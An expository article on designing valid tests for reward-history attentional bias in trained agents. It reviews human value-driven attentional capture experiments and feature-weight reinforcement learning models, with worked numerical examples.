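# Testing whether a trained agent's attention is biased toward previously rewarded features

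## What is being tested, and what a valid test needs

A reward-history bias is extra priority that an agent gives a feature because the feature brought reward in the past, beyond what the present task justifies. A feature is any property of what the agent perceives, such as a colour, a shape, a location or a word. Its reward history is the record of how often, and how much, reward has followed it for that particular agent. For example, suppose an agent moves about a simulated room and earns a point each time it touches a red object. After long training, its designers change the rule so that squares of any colour earn the point and being red earns nothing. The agent might quickly stop favouring red, or it might keep heading for red circles for thousands of moves when it could have earned points by touching blue squares. The second behaviour would be a reward-history bias.

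People show this kind of bias in laboratory experiments. A colour that once earned them money continues to draw their attention after it stops paying and no longer matters to the task, which psychologists call value-driven attentional capture. The same question applies to artificial agents because their goals also change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) say in *Position* that this is normal in real-world use, where priorities shift, regulations change, and developers revise safety constraints after training.

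### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent perceives something, acts, and receives a single number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn perceptions into actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to convert an input into an output. Training changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

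*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. An empty corridor that leads to a rewarded red object has a high value, even though the agent receives no immediate reward there. Many algorithms estimate values by tracking the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. A feature can therefore gain priority without ever being rewarded itself, because it tends to come before something that is.

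Reward also doesn't fully determine what an agent learns. If red and square always appeared together in training, they have the same reward history, and a rule based on either would have earned full reward. An agent that learns the unintended rule can pursue it competently in new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

### Four things called attention

Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, notes that "attention" has many definitions, some conflicting, and proposes that their common core is the flexible control of limited computational resources. Tests for reward-history bias use four different measures, all called "attention".

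Experimenters measure people's attention by recording gaze or response time. Vision is sharpest at the centre of the retina, so where the eye lands shows what a person has selected. People can also attend to something without moving their eyes, and response time then gives indirect evidence. If a red distractor slows the search for the target, it has probably drawn some attention away.

A network's attention is usually measured as the influence each part of the input has on the output, which a saliency map estimates. Some methods blur or mask a patch of the image and record how much the output changes, and others calculate the output's sensitivity to each pixel. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that no ground truth exists for such maps and that different methods can give different results for the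 same network.

Attention weights are part of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Each layer computes a new description of every token as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each token the description draws on. The attention weights are the coefficients in that sum. They lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

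The last measure is simple choice, or how often the agent goes to each object when a red circle and a blue square are both in the room.

Any of these can change while the others stay put. The gap between attention weights and influence is the easiest to show, because it follows from the arithmetic. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a token's contribution to a layer's output as a product:

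contribution = attention weight × (length of the token's vector ÷ length of the output) × cosine of the angle between them

A token with a weight of 0.6, a relative length of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.2 contributes 0.012. A token with a weight of 0.1, a relative length of 3 and a cosine of 0.8 contributes 0.24, twenty times as much. The mismatch between weight and contribution can be extreme in real models. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the attention heads (the parallel units that compute the weights) of widely used language models, although it carries almost no information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews work in which quite different sets of weights produced nearly identical predictions. Reward training could therefore shift the attention weights on a word without changing what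 the model does.

A red object can also influence an agent's output without the agent choosing it. A saliency map shows that the object matters to the output, but not whether the agent moves towards it or away from it. An agent that avoids red needs to detect it just as much as one that approaches it.

In people, even capture and choice can show opposite biases. *The Attention Habit II* (Anderson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which a colour had signalled an electric shock. The colour drew attention involuntarily, yet most participants avoided it when they could choose which colour to search through, though highly anxious participants did the reverse. A researcher who measured only capture could therefore report the opposite bias from one who measured only choice.

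Two further tools work with a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact, such as the position of the red object, from those activations. An activation edit overwrites some of the activations while the network runs, to test whether its behaviour changes.

### Competence and bias

If an agent heads for red while red is still rewarded, that does not show an attentional bias, because going to red is the right strategy. *Selection history* (Failing and Theeuwes, 2017) describes many experiments with this problem, in which people found a target faster when it promised more money. Participants had good reason to look for that target, so deliberate strategy explains the result. An automatic bias may also have contributed, but the experiments could not detect it because strategy and bias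 predicted the same behaviour.

To separate them, an experimenter has to make the old priority useless or, better, harmful. Failing and Theeuwes describe an experiment by Hickey and colleagues in which participants searched for an odd shape while a distractor in a different colour competed for their attention. The colours of the target and distractor could swap from one trial to the next. In one version, the experimenters told participants that the colours would swap after every high reward. Participants still attended preferentially to the colour that had just been rewarded, even though looking for it was now the wrong strategy and put their earnings at risk.

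Deliberate search can show the same excess. Anderson and colleagues describe a task with two acceptable targets in different colours, where one colour was always quicker to search through. People tended to favour the previously rewarded colour even when it was the slower one. Involuntary capture has no obvious counterpart in a game-playing network, which has no separate intention for the capture to override. But for both people and networks, we can define the bias as more attention to a previously rewarded feature than the present task justifies.

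Biased attention can be hard to tell from sensible persistence. An agent can learn that red is no longer rewarded only by touching red and getting nothing, so it makes sense to keep trying red for a while, and for longer if rewards have come and gone before. A fair test compares the agent with another that has the same evidence about the new rule but no history of reward for red.

### What a valid test needs

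The experimenter must first know the reward history. In a purpose-built game, a log of what the agent touched and what it earned is enough, unless some features always appeared together. If red objects were always squares, for example, the experimenter cannot tell from the log whether the agent learned to follow the color or the shape. A feature-conflict test can show which it learned by putting the two features on different objects and recording which one the agent follows.

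The test then needs a phase in which the feature no longer earns reward and nothing else has changed. A test that switches which feature earns the reward and holds the rest of the scene fixed is a counterfactual reward test. Holding the rest fixed is hard because an intervention can change more than its target. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls such an intervention "fat-hand", a term borrowed from the study of causation. Moving the red objects to a far corner when they stop earning reward would be a fat-hand intervention, because if the agent then ignored them, the distance might be the cause.

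The comparison feature is where tests most often go wrong, I would say in people and machines alike.

The agent has been rewarded for finding red, but it has also sought red out thousands of times, and this selection history might draw its attention to red even without reward. *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* controlled for this by training eighteen further participants on a similar search task for a flat $25, with no reward feedback. *Value-based attention capture* used a within-participant control in its first experiment, which had three target colours, one that brought reward, one that brought losses and one that brought neither. Failing and Theeuwes report that in their own work rewarded stimuli captured attention even when compared with stimuli that participants had selected equally often without reward. So in people, reward has an effect beyond that of selection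 alone.

An experiment on a language model gives a reason not to assume the same of machines. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave a model ten of its earlier attempts at a programming problem, without their scores. The share of new answers that matched one of those attempts rose from 16.3% to 34.3%. Matches to the worst attempt rose from 0.7% to 3.1% of answers, while matches to the best rose only from 1.1% to 1.8%. Familiarity alone produced this repetition, but a researcher without an equally familiar control could easily have attributed it to reward.

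Such a control needs careful design when the agent learns only from reward. A person will search for green circles on request, but the agent soon stops touching anything that isn't rewarded. One solution is to include trials where a green object is the only object in the room, and touching it starts the next trial but gives no reward. Another is to give a large reward for red and a small one for green, and compare the two afterwards.

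The comparison feature must also be equally visible to the agent, which is hard for people to judge by eye. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined a maze experiment that offered agents a choice between a line and a gem. The software shrank each image from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent received it, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. The agents still preferred the gem after the researchers corrected this imbalance, but until then poor visibility could have explained the preference. A good general safeguard is to reward half the agents for choosing red and the other half for choosing green. A bias caused by reward history will then follow the rewarded colour, whereas one caused by visibility will favour the same colour in both groups.

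A valid test has to measure an effect on behaviour as well as report saliency maps or attention weights. Beylier and colleagues state that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses the features they highlight. Behavioural evidence is often missing. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. For the agent in the room, the natural measures are how often it touches a red circle when a blue square is in reach, and how much reward it loses by doing so.

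Finally, the test needs enough separately trained agents. A thousand test episodes with one network measure its behavior precisely but don't show whether other networks trained the same way would behave similarly. An agent's initial weights and training experience are both random and depend on a number called the seed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the resulting differences between agents to those between individual rats in a maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse which of two objects an agent went for. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the estimated effect of one training objective was positive in two runs and negative in a third.

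The number of agents needed depends on the question. For average scores, *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark study, found that the margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) shrank from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, with small gains after that on most tasks. Detecting a bias that appears in only a few agents takes far more. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which about 5% of runs failed badly, and a sample of ten runs included none of these failures about 60% of the time. At that failure rate, 59 agents are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

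### Frozen networks and agents that keep learning

Most trained agents stop learning before anyone uses them. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix", and their examples include the Go program AlphaGo. Reward affects most game-playing agents only by changing their network's weights, and a frozen network's weights no longer change. If the designers of the red-seeking agent freeze it and then stop rewarding red, the network's inputs stay the same and the agent will keep heading for red indefinitely. Because it cannot unlearn, we can learn little from its persistence alone. Testing a frozen network when red and square no longer occur together can still show which feature its policy relies on, and how strongly, but not how hard that reliance would be to dislodge.

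Measuring how quickly the bias fades requires the agent to keep learning under the new rule. The tester records how many further trials pass before the agent visits red no more often than the comparison colour, and how much reward it forgoes in the meantime. Because all learning takes time, these figures are meaningful only when compared with those of an agent without the same reward history. Some commercial systems learn while in use. Behdin and colleagues cite Cursor Tab, a code-suggestion tool that its developers update from users' reactions every hour and a half to two hours.

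Transformers complicate the division, because a network with frozen weights can still adapt if its input includes a record of recent actions and rewards. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) reports on a transformer trained only on random decision problems. With its weights frozen, it completed 100 rounds of experience on a small grid with a cliff, a kind of task that was not in its training, and ended within 0.06 steps of the best possible average of 4.50. If a network like that kept attending to red after red stopped being rewarded, the result would be informative because the network was able to adapt.

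General-purpose language models may not have those means to the same degree. Kwon and colleagues gave six of them scored earlier attempts at programming problems, then repeated the test with random or inverted scores. In 213 of the 360 pairings of a model with a problem, seeing the attempts brought no improvement over answering without them. Another 133 improved, but did at least as well with false scores. The true scores gave the best result in only 14. A language model that sticks with a previously rewarded option during a conversation may therefore have a reward-history bias, or it may make little use of rewards that arrive as text. Applying the same change of reward to options with no reward history would distinguish these two explanations.

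## The colour-search experiment in people

The usual experiment on value-driven attentional capture has two phases. Participants first earn money for attending to a colour, and are then tested on whether that colour slows them down when it is no longer relevant. *Value-driven attentional capture* (Anderson, Laurent and Yantis, 2011) set the pattern for much of the later work. Earlier studies had rewarded people for attending to faces, words or complicated shapes, which caused no distraction once they became irrelevant. The 2011 paper tested colour, a simpler feature.

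### Training and test

Each training trial began with a cross in the middle of a black screen. About half a second later, six circles of different colours appeared in a ring around it. Exactly one circle, the target, was red or green. It contained a short white line, and the participant had 600 milliseconds (ms) to press one key if the line was vertical and another if it was horizontal. The lines in the other five circles sloped at 45 degrees, so participants had to find the target before they could answer.

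After a correct answer, the screen showed the money earned and the running total. For half of the 26 participants, red was the high-paying colour. A correct response to a red target earned 5 cents with a probability of 0.8 and 1 cent with a probability of 0.2, while green had the reverse odds. A red target was worth 4.2 cents on average and a green one 1.8 cents. For the other half, green paid more. Nobody told participants the odds, but they had 1,008 trials in which to learn them. Either line could appear in a target of either colour, so the size of the payment depended on the colour and not on which key was correct.

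The test phase had 480 trials. The screen now showed one diamond among five circles, or one circle among five diamonds, and participants reported the line inside the odd shape. Correct answers no longer earned money. All six shapes differed in colour, the odd shape was never red or green, and the experimenters told participants to ignore colour. On a quarter of the trials one of the other five shapes was red, on another quarter one was green, and on the remaining half neither colour appeared. A red shape doesn't stand out in a display of six colours, and it never contained the answer, so participants had no reason to look at it.

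Correct responses took 665 ms on average when neither old target colour was present, 673 ms when the low-paying colour was present and 681 ms when the high-paying one was. The high-paying colour therefore slowed responses by 16 ms, or about 2.4%. Error rates didn't differ, so people weren't trading speed for accuracy. Eight other people took the test without training and responded about equally fast whichever colours were present.

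The fastest quarter of responses also showed the slowing, so it was not due only to a few very slow trials. The old colour might still have made people hesitate without drawing their attention anywhere. Anderson and colleagues tested this in a later experiment, using the fact that people are slow to return their attention to a place they have just withdrawn it from. They looked at trials that had no high-paying distractor but came right after a trial that did. Responses were 66 ms slower when the target appeared where the distractor had been than when it appeared elsewhere, which suggests that the distractor had drawn attention.

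That later experiment had 24 new participants, a shorter training phase of 240 trials, and payments of 10 and 2 cents. The high-paying colour slowed participants by 15 ms. Nineteen of them returned 4 to 21 days later and repeated the test without further training. The slowing was then 16 ms.

The bias also carries over to a different task. In *Reward and Attentional Control in Visual Search*, Yantis, Anderson and colleagues trained 21 people on the colour search and then asked them to identify a white letter while ignoring coloured letters on either side. Side letters assigned to a different response from the white letter interfered about 12 ms more when they had the high-paying colour than the low-paying one.

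### Reward or practice

Selection history alone might explain the slowing, without the monetary reward, since participants had searched for red or green a thousand times by the end of the long training phase. Shiffrin and Schneider showed in 1977 that a letter people have searched for over very long training keeps attracting attention after it becomes irrelevant to the task. *Learned prioritization yields attentional biases through selection history* (Munneke, Corbett and van der Burg, 2020) cites three later studies that found lasting biases towards unrewarded targets in tasks very like the colour search.

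Anderson and colleagues repeated the training without reward, giving ten new people the same 1,008 trials for a flat fee. In the test, these people took 602 ms to respond with neither colour present, 606 ms with red and 593 ms with green. The colours did not appear to capture attention, but the sample was very small. The margin of error, calculated from the published test statistic, is roughly 15 ms in either direction, about as large as the effect in question.

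*Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* provides stronger evidence through its unrewarded control group of eighteen people. In its test, all the shapes were white except for one red or green distractor, which stood out and slowed everyone to some extent. The unrewarded group found a colour they had searched for no more distracting than one they had always ignored. Yantis and colleagues report that the high-paying colour slowed the rewarded group by 27 ms more than a former target colour slowed the unrewarded group (p = 0.025). The 2011 paper does not compare the groups directly in this way.

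The other answer is to compare the high-paying colour with the low-paying one, since both were targets equally often and people should be equally practised at finding them. In the rewarded group of *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, also eighteen people, the high-paying colour was more distracting (p = 0.004). In the 2011 experiments, where the distractor didn't stand out, the difference was 8 ms after long training and 7 ms after short training. Anderson and colleagues did not test that difference directly. They report a significant linear trend across the three conditions, but because the conditions are equally spaced, the trend depends only on the two ends and so compares the high-paying colour with no old colour at all. When the fifty people from the two rewarded experiments are combined, the difference between the colours is statistically significant, though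 not by a wide margin.

Munneke and colleagues question whether this comparison really holds selection history constant. People may learn during training to prioritise the better-paying colour, and that habit may be what persists. To show that such a habit could be enough, they trained people to rank colours without paying them for it. Each display had two coloured shapes among six grey ones, and a rule learned beforehand determined which of the two colours held the target. In one experiment the ranking was circular (red over green, green over blue, blue over red), so no colour had priority overall. In the other it was fixed, with one colour ranked above both of the others and one below both. Participants then searched for an odd shape, as in the usual test. Only the fixed ranking had a lasting effect, with distractors in the high-priority colour slowing people more than those in the low-priority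 colour.

Two former targets can therefore capture attention unequally with no money involved. But the parallel with the colour search is imperfect, because people in the fixed ranking also selected the colours unequally often. The top colour held the target in two of the three pairings and the bottom colour in none. In the colour search, red and green appeared equally often but never together, so participants never had to choose between them.

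Response times during training don't show which explanation is right either. In the rewarded group of eighteen, people found high-paying targets only 3 ms faster on average, which gives little sign of a general strategy. But those who responded faster to the high-paying colour in training were also more distracted by it later (a correlation of 0.55). This correlation fits the proposal of Munneke and colleagues and the simpler idea that some people learn more from rewards than others equally well. The bias begins with reward under both explanations, but they differ in whether reward acts on attention directly or by changing what people practise.

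### Colours that were never targets

A cleaner test would pair a colour with money while giving people no reason to search for it. Bucker and Theeuwes (2016), in *Pavlovian reward learning underlies value driven attentional capture*, did this with 24 people. Participants watched a cross in the centre of the screen and pressed a key each of the 24 times it rotated. Between rotations, 96 displays of shapes appeared around the cross, each with a single blue or yellow shape. After each display, participants received 10 cents if the shape had one colour and 1 cent if it had the other. The payments did not depend on what participants did, and everyone finished with €5.28.

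They then searched for an odd grey shape, this time without reward, and on two-thirds of the trials one of the other shapes was blue or yellow. Accuracy was 80% when this distractor had the high-paying colour and 82% when it had the low-paying one (p = 0.040). Response times were almost the same, at 772 and 768 ms.

Participants might still have glanced at the coloured shapes during the first phase and received money just afterwards, which would have rewarded the glance. In a second experiment, Bucker and Theeuwes therefore showed the coloured shape in the centre of the screen, where people were already looking. This time response times differed significantly (729 ms against 720 ms, p = 0.032), but accuracy did not.

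Both colours also slowed responses by 35 to 47 ms compared with trials that had no coloured distractor, but any lone coloured shape among grey ones can do that, so only the difference between the two colours is evidence about reward. That difference was small and barely reached conventional significance, in accuracy in one experiment and in speed in the other. A score that combines the two measures, response time divided by the proportion of correct answers, showed the difference in both experiments. The results support the view that pairing a feature with reward is sufficient to bias attention towards it, even if it was never a target, but two experiments with 24 people each are not enough to establish this firmly.

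### When capture fades

If capture comes from learning that a colour predicts money, it ought to weaken once people see the colour repeatedly without being paid, which psychologists call extinction. Milner, MacLean and Giesbrecht (2023), in *The persistence of value-driven attention capture is task-dependent*, looked for extinction in five experiments, one of which they ran twice. Participants first searched for two target colours. Correct answers earned 5 cents on 80% of trials with one colour and nothing with the other. A week later the participants did 1,600 test trials without reward, several times as many as in the 2011 study. Milner and colleagues measured capture by comparing the paid colour with the unpaid one, which participants had practised finding equally.

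| Experiment | People analysed | What they searched for in the test | Trials with an old target colour | Effect of past reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | The same two colours | All | Faster responses to the paid colour, shrinking but still present at the end |
| 2, first run | 22 | Two new colours | All | None |
| 2, second run | 19 | Two new colours | All | None |
| 3 | 17 | An odd shape | All | No overall capture |
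| 4 | 19 | Two new colours | Half | None |
| 5 | 35 | An odd shape | Half | Capture, absent by the last 100 trials |

An irrelevant colour reliably captured attention only in Experiment 5, which used the same kind of test as the 2011 study. Milner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people looking for an odd shape may notice anything distinctive, whereas people looking for two particular colours can ignore everything else. The second is that people find it harder to ignore a distractor they see less often. Either explanation would mean that people can avoid capture under some conditions.

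The experiments don't isolate these causes, though. Experiment 5 differed from Experiment 3 in how often the old colours appeared, but it also had twice as many people and half as much training. The extra people alone might explain why only one of the experiments found capture.

The evidence for fading is also uneven. In Experiment 5, the gap between the rewarded and unrewarded colours clearly narrowed as the test went on. For the last 100 trials, Milner and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.55, so the data favoured "no capture" over "capture" by less than two to one. This is compatible with either complete extinction or a small remaining effect. In Experiments 3 and 5, responses with the rewarded distractor sped up relative to those with the unrewarded one, so participants may have learned to suppress the rewarded colour specifically.

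Past reward affected responses for much longer when the colour was still part of the task, as in Experiment 1. By the end of the test, participants had seen the paid colour 800 times without payment and still responded to it faster than to the unpaid colour, although both colours were by then equally useful for the task.

The difference between time away from the task and repeated exposure without reward may explain why these results seem to contradict reports of long-lasting capture, which Yantis and colleagues mention finding up to eight months after training. The people who returned to the laboratory in 2011 had previously seen the high-paying colour as a distractor on only 60 unrewarded trials, compared with 400 in Milner's fifth experiment. During months away, a person gets no evidence in the laboratory that the colour has stopped paying. Even the early data showed some fading within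 a session, since the gap between high-paying and low-paying distractors in *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* narrowed over 480 test trials.

Paying people for something else doesn't necessarily weaken their bias toward previously rewarded colours. In another experiment by Yantis and colleagues, these colours still distracted participants who were earning money during the test for finding the odd shape. Capture was greatest just after a trial that had paid more than expected (a positive prediction error) and was not significant after one that had paid less than expected.

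### Changing what the colour predicts

In the experiments so far, the reward stopped. An experiment can also keep a colour predicting the same outcome while changing what that outcome is worth. Capture should change as soon as people learn the new value if it depends on the outcome's current value, but it should change little if training has attached the priority to the colour itself.

Earlier researchers had tried to separate these possibilities by pairing images with a drink or the smell of chocolate and then letting people eat or drink their fill. Some found that the bias then weakened, and others found that it didn't. Le, Watson and Le Pelley (2024), in *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli*, point out that looking at the rewarded image carried no penalty in those tasks, so people may have looked at it by choice.

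Their own task used eye tracking instead of the 2011 search. Participants had to move their eyes as fast as possible to a diamond among circles, one of which was blue or orange. The colour of that circle signalled which fruit they could win on that trial, for example a lemon for blue and a banana for orange. At first one fruit was worth 500 points and the other 10, and the points were later converted to money. Anyone who looked at the coloured circle before the diamond lost the fruit. Participants still looked more often at the colour that signalled the valuable fruit, so they lost the larger prize more often than the smaller one.

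After 384 training trials, the experimenters told 51 people that both fruits were now worth 10 points and another 55 that both were worth 500. Everyone could state the new values correctly, but both groups kept looking more often at the old high-value colour throughout the 192 test trials. About half of the participants saw which fruit they had won or lost on each trial, and seeing this made no detectable difference to the bias.

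Swapping the values had a different effect in a further experiment with 86 people. One group kept the original values, and its bias persisted. A second group learned that the values had swapped but no longer saw which fruit it was winning, and its bias disappeared without reversing. A third group had the same swap but did see the fruit, and its bias moved towards the colour that now signalled 500 points. This reversal narrowly missed significance over all trials (p = 0.051), but it was significant among the fastest eye movements (p = 0.017), where reward effects are usually strongest.

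Le and colleagues suggest that changing an attentional habit takes effort, and that people make the effort only when one outcome is worth more than the other. This explains why the bias survived when the two fruits became equal. It fits the third group less well, because they gained nothing from the change. Looking at a coloured circle cancels the fruit it signals, so a bias towards the newly valuable colour made them lose the better fruit more often. That group's result is easier to explain if people simply relearned which colour goes with which value, but relearning doesn't explain why the announcement alone removed the bias in the second group.

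The experiments show that equalising two rewards and swapping them can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a bias is flexible. An experimenter who had only equalised the rewards would have concluded that attention does not depend on the outcome's current value.

### Size and dependability

In the original colour search, a formerly high-paying colour adds 15 or 16 ms to responses that take about two-thirds of a second. The delay is about half as long when measured against a low-paying colour that people had searched for just as often.

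Differences of this size are small compared with the variation between people. In Bucker and Theeuwes's second experiment, the gap between the high-paying and low-paying colours averaged 9 ms, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation of 18 ms. At that ratio, an experiment needs nearly forty people for an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and one with twenty people has about an even chance. The number needed may be higher, because small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the effect. It is therefore unsurprising that some studies find an effect of reward and others don't. The same problem weakens the null results of Milner and colleagues, most of which came from about twenty people. However, each person in their experiments did many more trials, which reduces the noise.

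Eye movements show the effect more clearly. In the training phases of all three experiments by Le and colleagues, which included 192 people in total, the colour that signalled the larger reward drew more looks. Their test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. Rewards were still available in that phase, but looking at the colour forfeited them, so trying to earn more can't explain the result. It is therefore fairly well established that reward can draw attention against a person's interests. It is much less clear how long the effect lasts after the rewards stop, and in which tasks.

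Response times are a poor measure of how biased a particular person is. With an average gap of 9 ms and a standard deviation of 18 ms, about a third of participants would show a gap in the opposite direction, partly through measurement noise. Anderson and colleagues found that people who could hold fewer items in visual memory showed more capture, with a correlation of −0.47 in each of their two rewarded experiments. Milner and colleagues looked for the same relationship and did not find it.

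## Predicting attention from reward history in choices among many features

The colour search gives one measure of bias per person, after training has ended. A learning model uses a person's past choices and the rewards they earned to estimate how much weight each feature carries on every trial. Researchers can then compare this estimate with where the person looks or what they pick next. The same equations also predict how a feature's weight should change after the reward stops.

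### A task with one useful dimension

*Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms* (Niv, Daniel and colleagues, 2015) studies how people learn which aspects of a complicated object matter. Each trial of the task shows three objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Each dimension has three features, so one object might be a red dotted square and another a green wavy circle. The participant picks an object and earns a point or nothing.

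Only one dimension affects the reward, and one feature in that dimension, the target, is the most likely to earn a point. If the target is red, choosing the red object earns a point with probability 0.75, and choosing either of the other two earns one with probability 0.25. The features recombine at random on every trial, so red may come with a square on one trial and a triangle on the next. Participants know these rules but have to find the target by trial and error. In later versions, a message after 25 or 30 trials announces a new game with a new target.

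Three features in each of three dimensions make 27 possible objects, too many to learn about separately in so few trials. Radulescu, Daniel and Niv (2016) report in *The effects of aging on the interaction between reinforcement learning and attention* that earlier work compared several models on this task. Models with selective attention predicted people's choices better than both a model that learned a value for each whole object and one that made statistically optimal use of the evidence.

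### Feature weights that decay

The model that Radulescu and colleagues used keeps one weight, W, for each of the nine features. An object's value is the sum of the weights of its features:

V = W(colour) + W(shape) + W(texture)

After the outcome, the weights change as follows:

for each feature of the chosen object: new W = old W + η × (R − V)

for every other feature: new W = (1 − d) × old W

R is the reward, 1 or 0, and R − V is the prediction error. The learning rate η sets how far one outcome moves the weights, and the decay rate d sets how much weight a feature loses when the learner chooses an object without it. The weights of all three features of the chosen object change by the same amount, because the learner can't tell from the outcome which feature mattered. The probability of choosing an object is e^(βV) divided by the sum of e^(βV) over all three objects. With a larger β, the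 learner picks the most valuable object more consistently.

Suppose η is 0.3, d is 0.5 and every weight starts at zero. The learner chooses a red dotted square and earns a point. The object's value was 0, so the prediction error is 1, and the weights for red, dots and square each rise to 0.30. Next the learner chooses a red wavy circle and earns another point. This object's value was 0.30, all from red, so the error is 0.70 and the weight of each of its features rises by 0.21. Red is now at 0.51, and circle and waves are at 0.21. Square and dots have decayed to 0.15.

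Square and dots would still be at 0.30 without decay and at zero with complete decay. When a learner consistently chooses red, the shape and texture paired with it change from trial to trial, so decay keeps removing the weight those incidental features gained while red accumulates weight. Radulescu and colleagues therefore interpret the decay rate as the width of an attentional filter, with faster decay meaning narrower attention.

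Twenty-seven younger adults and 27 adults aged 65 to 80 each completed roughly 1,500 trials. In both groups, the model with decay predicted choices in games left out of the fitting better than the same model without decay. The median decay rate was 0.42 in the younger group and 0.52 in the older one. People with lower decay rates chose the target more often, so in this task it helped to keep learning about features other than the favoured one.

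However, the decay rate is inferred from choices, and fast forgetting would produce the same pattern. People's scores on a working-memory test did not predict their decay rates, which is some evidence against forgetting, but Radulescu and colleagues leave both explanations open. The difference matters for reward-history bias because forgetting destroys a weight, whereas a filter might only hide it.

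### What happens to red when the reward stops

Suppose that no choice earns anything after the second trial. Red starts at 0.51, and its later weight depends on what the learner chooses:

| Unrewarded trials so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses red with changing shapes and textures | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Chooses the red wavy circle every time | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
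| Chooses other colours | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

In the top row, red appears first with a hatched triangle, then with the dotted square, the wavy circle and the hatched triangle again. Its weight falls quickly, but more slowly near the end because some of the features that appear with it now have negative weights, which account for part of the shortfall in reward.

The middle row is stranger because red keeps a positive value after the reward stops. The red wavy circle had a value of 0.93 at that point, and each prediction error then lowers the values of its three features equally. Circle and waves drop to −0.10 while red is still at 0.20. The three values now sum to zero, so the missing reward causes no further prediction error, and red stays at 0.20 for as long as the learner chooses only that object.

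This leftover weight can strongly affect choice. Suppose β is 5 and the learner must choose among a red hatched triangle, a green wavy square and a yellow dotted circle. Just before the reward stops, the model picks the red object 51% of the time. After four unrewarded choices of the red wavy circle, it picks the red object 68% of the time. The percentage rises even though red has lost more than half its weight, because circle and waves have lost more.

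These figures only follow from the equations, and the experiments with this task did not test them. But they suggest that if an experimenter stops rewarding a single red object and the agent loses interest in it, red itself may still attract the agent's attention. Presenting red in new combinations would test this.

### Measuring attention independently of choice

In *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments*, Leong, Radulescu and colleagues (2017) measured attention independently of participants' choices. They built each object from pictures of a face, a landmark and a tool, stacked in a column. Each kind of picture stayed in its own row of the screen, so an eye tracker could record what share of each trial a participant spent looking at each kind. The analysis covered 25 people, who did the task in a brain scanner.

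Leong and colleagues also used brain scans to measure attention. They trained a classifier on each person's brain activity from a separate task in which the person was told which kind of picture to attend to. The classifier identified the attended kind 87.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On every trial of the main task, it estimated the probability that the person was attending to each of the three kinds.

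The classifier's estimates correlated only moderately with the eye-tracking shares (r = 0.34), so Leong and colleagues multiplied the two and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For example, gaze shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and classifier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give combined attention of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Before multiplying, they blended each measure with equal thirds to reduce noise, using the proportions that best explained the person's choices. The combined measure therefore depends partly on those choices, though the raw gaze data do not.

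Attention then enters the learning model in two places:

V = the sum, over the three dimensions, of attention to the dimension × weight of the object's feature in it

new weight = old weight + η × attention to the dimension × (R − V)

In this model, called attention-weighted reinforcement learning, the second equation updates only the weights of the chosen object's features, and all other weights stay as they were. In the earlier example, if attention is 0.8 on colour and 0.1 each on shape and texture, and η is 0.3, then after the same two rewards red has a weight of 0.43, square and dots have 0.03, and circle and waves have 0.02. Measured attention, rather than decay, now keeps the incidental features from gaining much weight.

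Leong and colleagues compared this model with versions in which attention affected only choice, only learning, or neither. The full model predicted choices best for 21 of the 25 participants, and near the end of a game it predicted about 70% of choices. It also predicted best in the games that participants failed to learn, which were more than half of the total, so its advantage doesn't depend on participants who had already found the target and were attending to it. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which tracks expected value, matched the full model's values better than those of the other versions. Activity in the striatum matched the full model's prediction errors.

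The measure records attention to a whole dimension, which limits its use for studying reward-history bias. A participant who looks along the row of tools may be looking for the rewarded wrench or comparing all three tools. The experiment can show that reward draws attention to tools, but not that it draws attention to the wrench in particular.

Attention to dimensions and attention to features also lead to different predictions about new objects. *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (2024) describes a model that learns an attention weight for each dimension and multiplies it by the learned weights of individual features. After learning to attend to colour, such a model would still favour colour when every colour was new. If reward had raised only the weight for red, the weights for new colours would start from zero. A test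 for reward-history bias could therefore include colours the agent has never seen, to find out how general the bias is.

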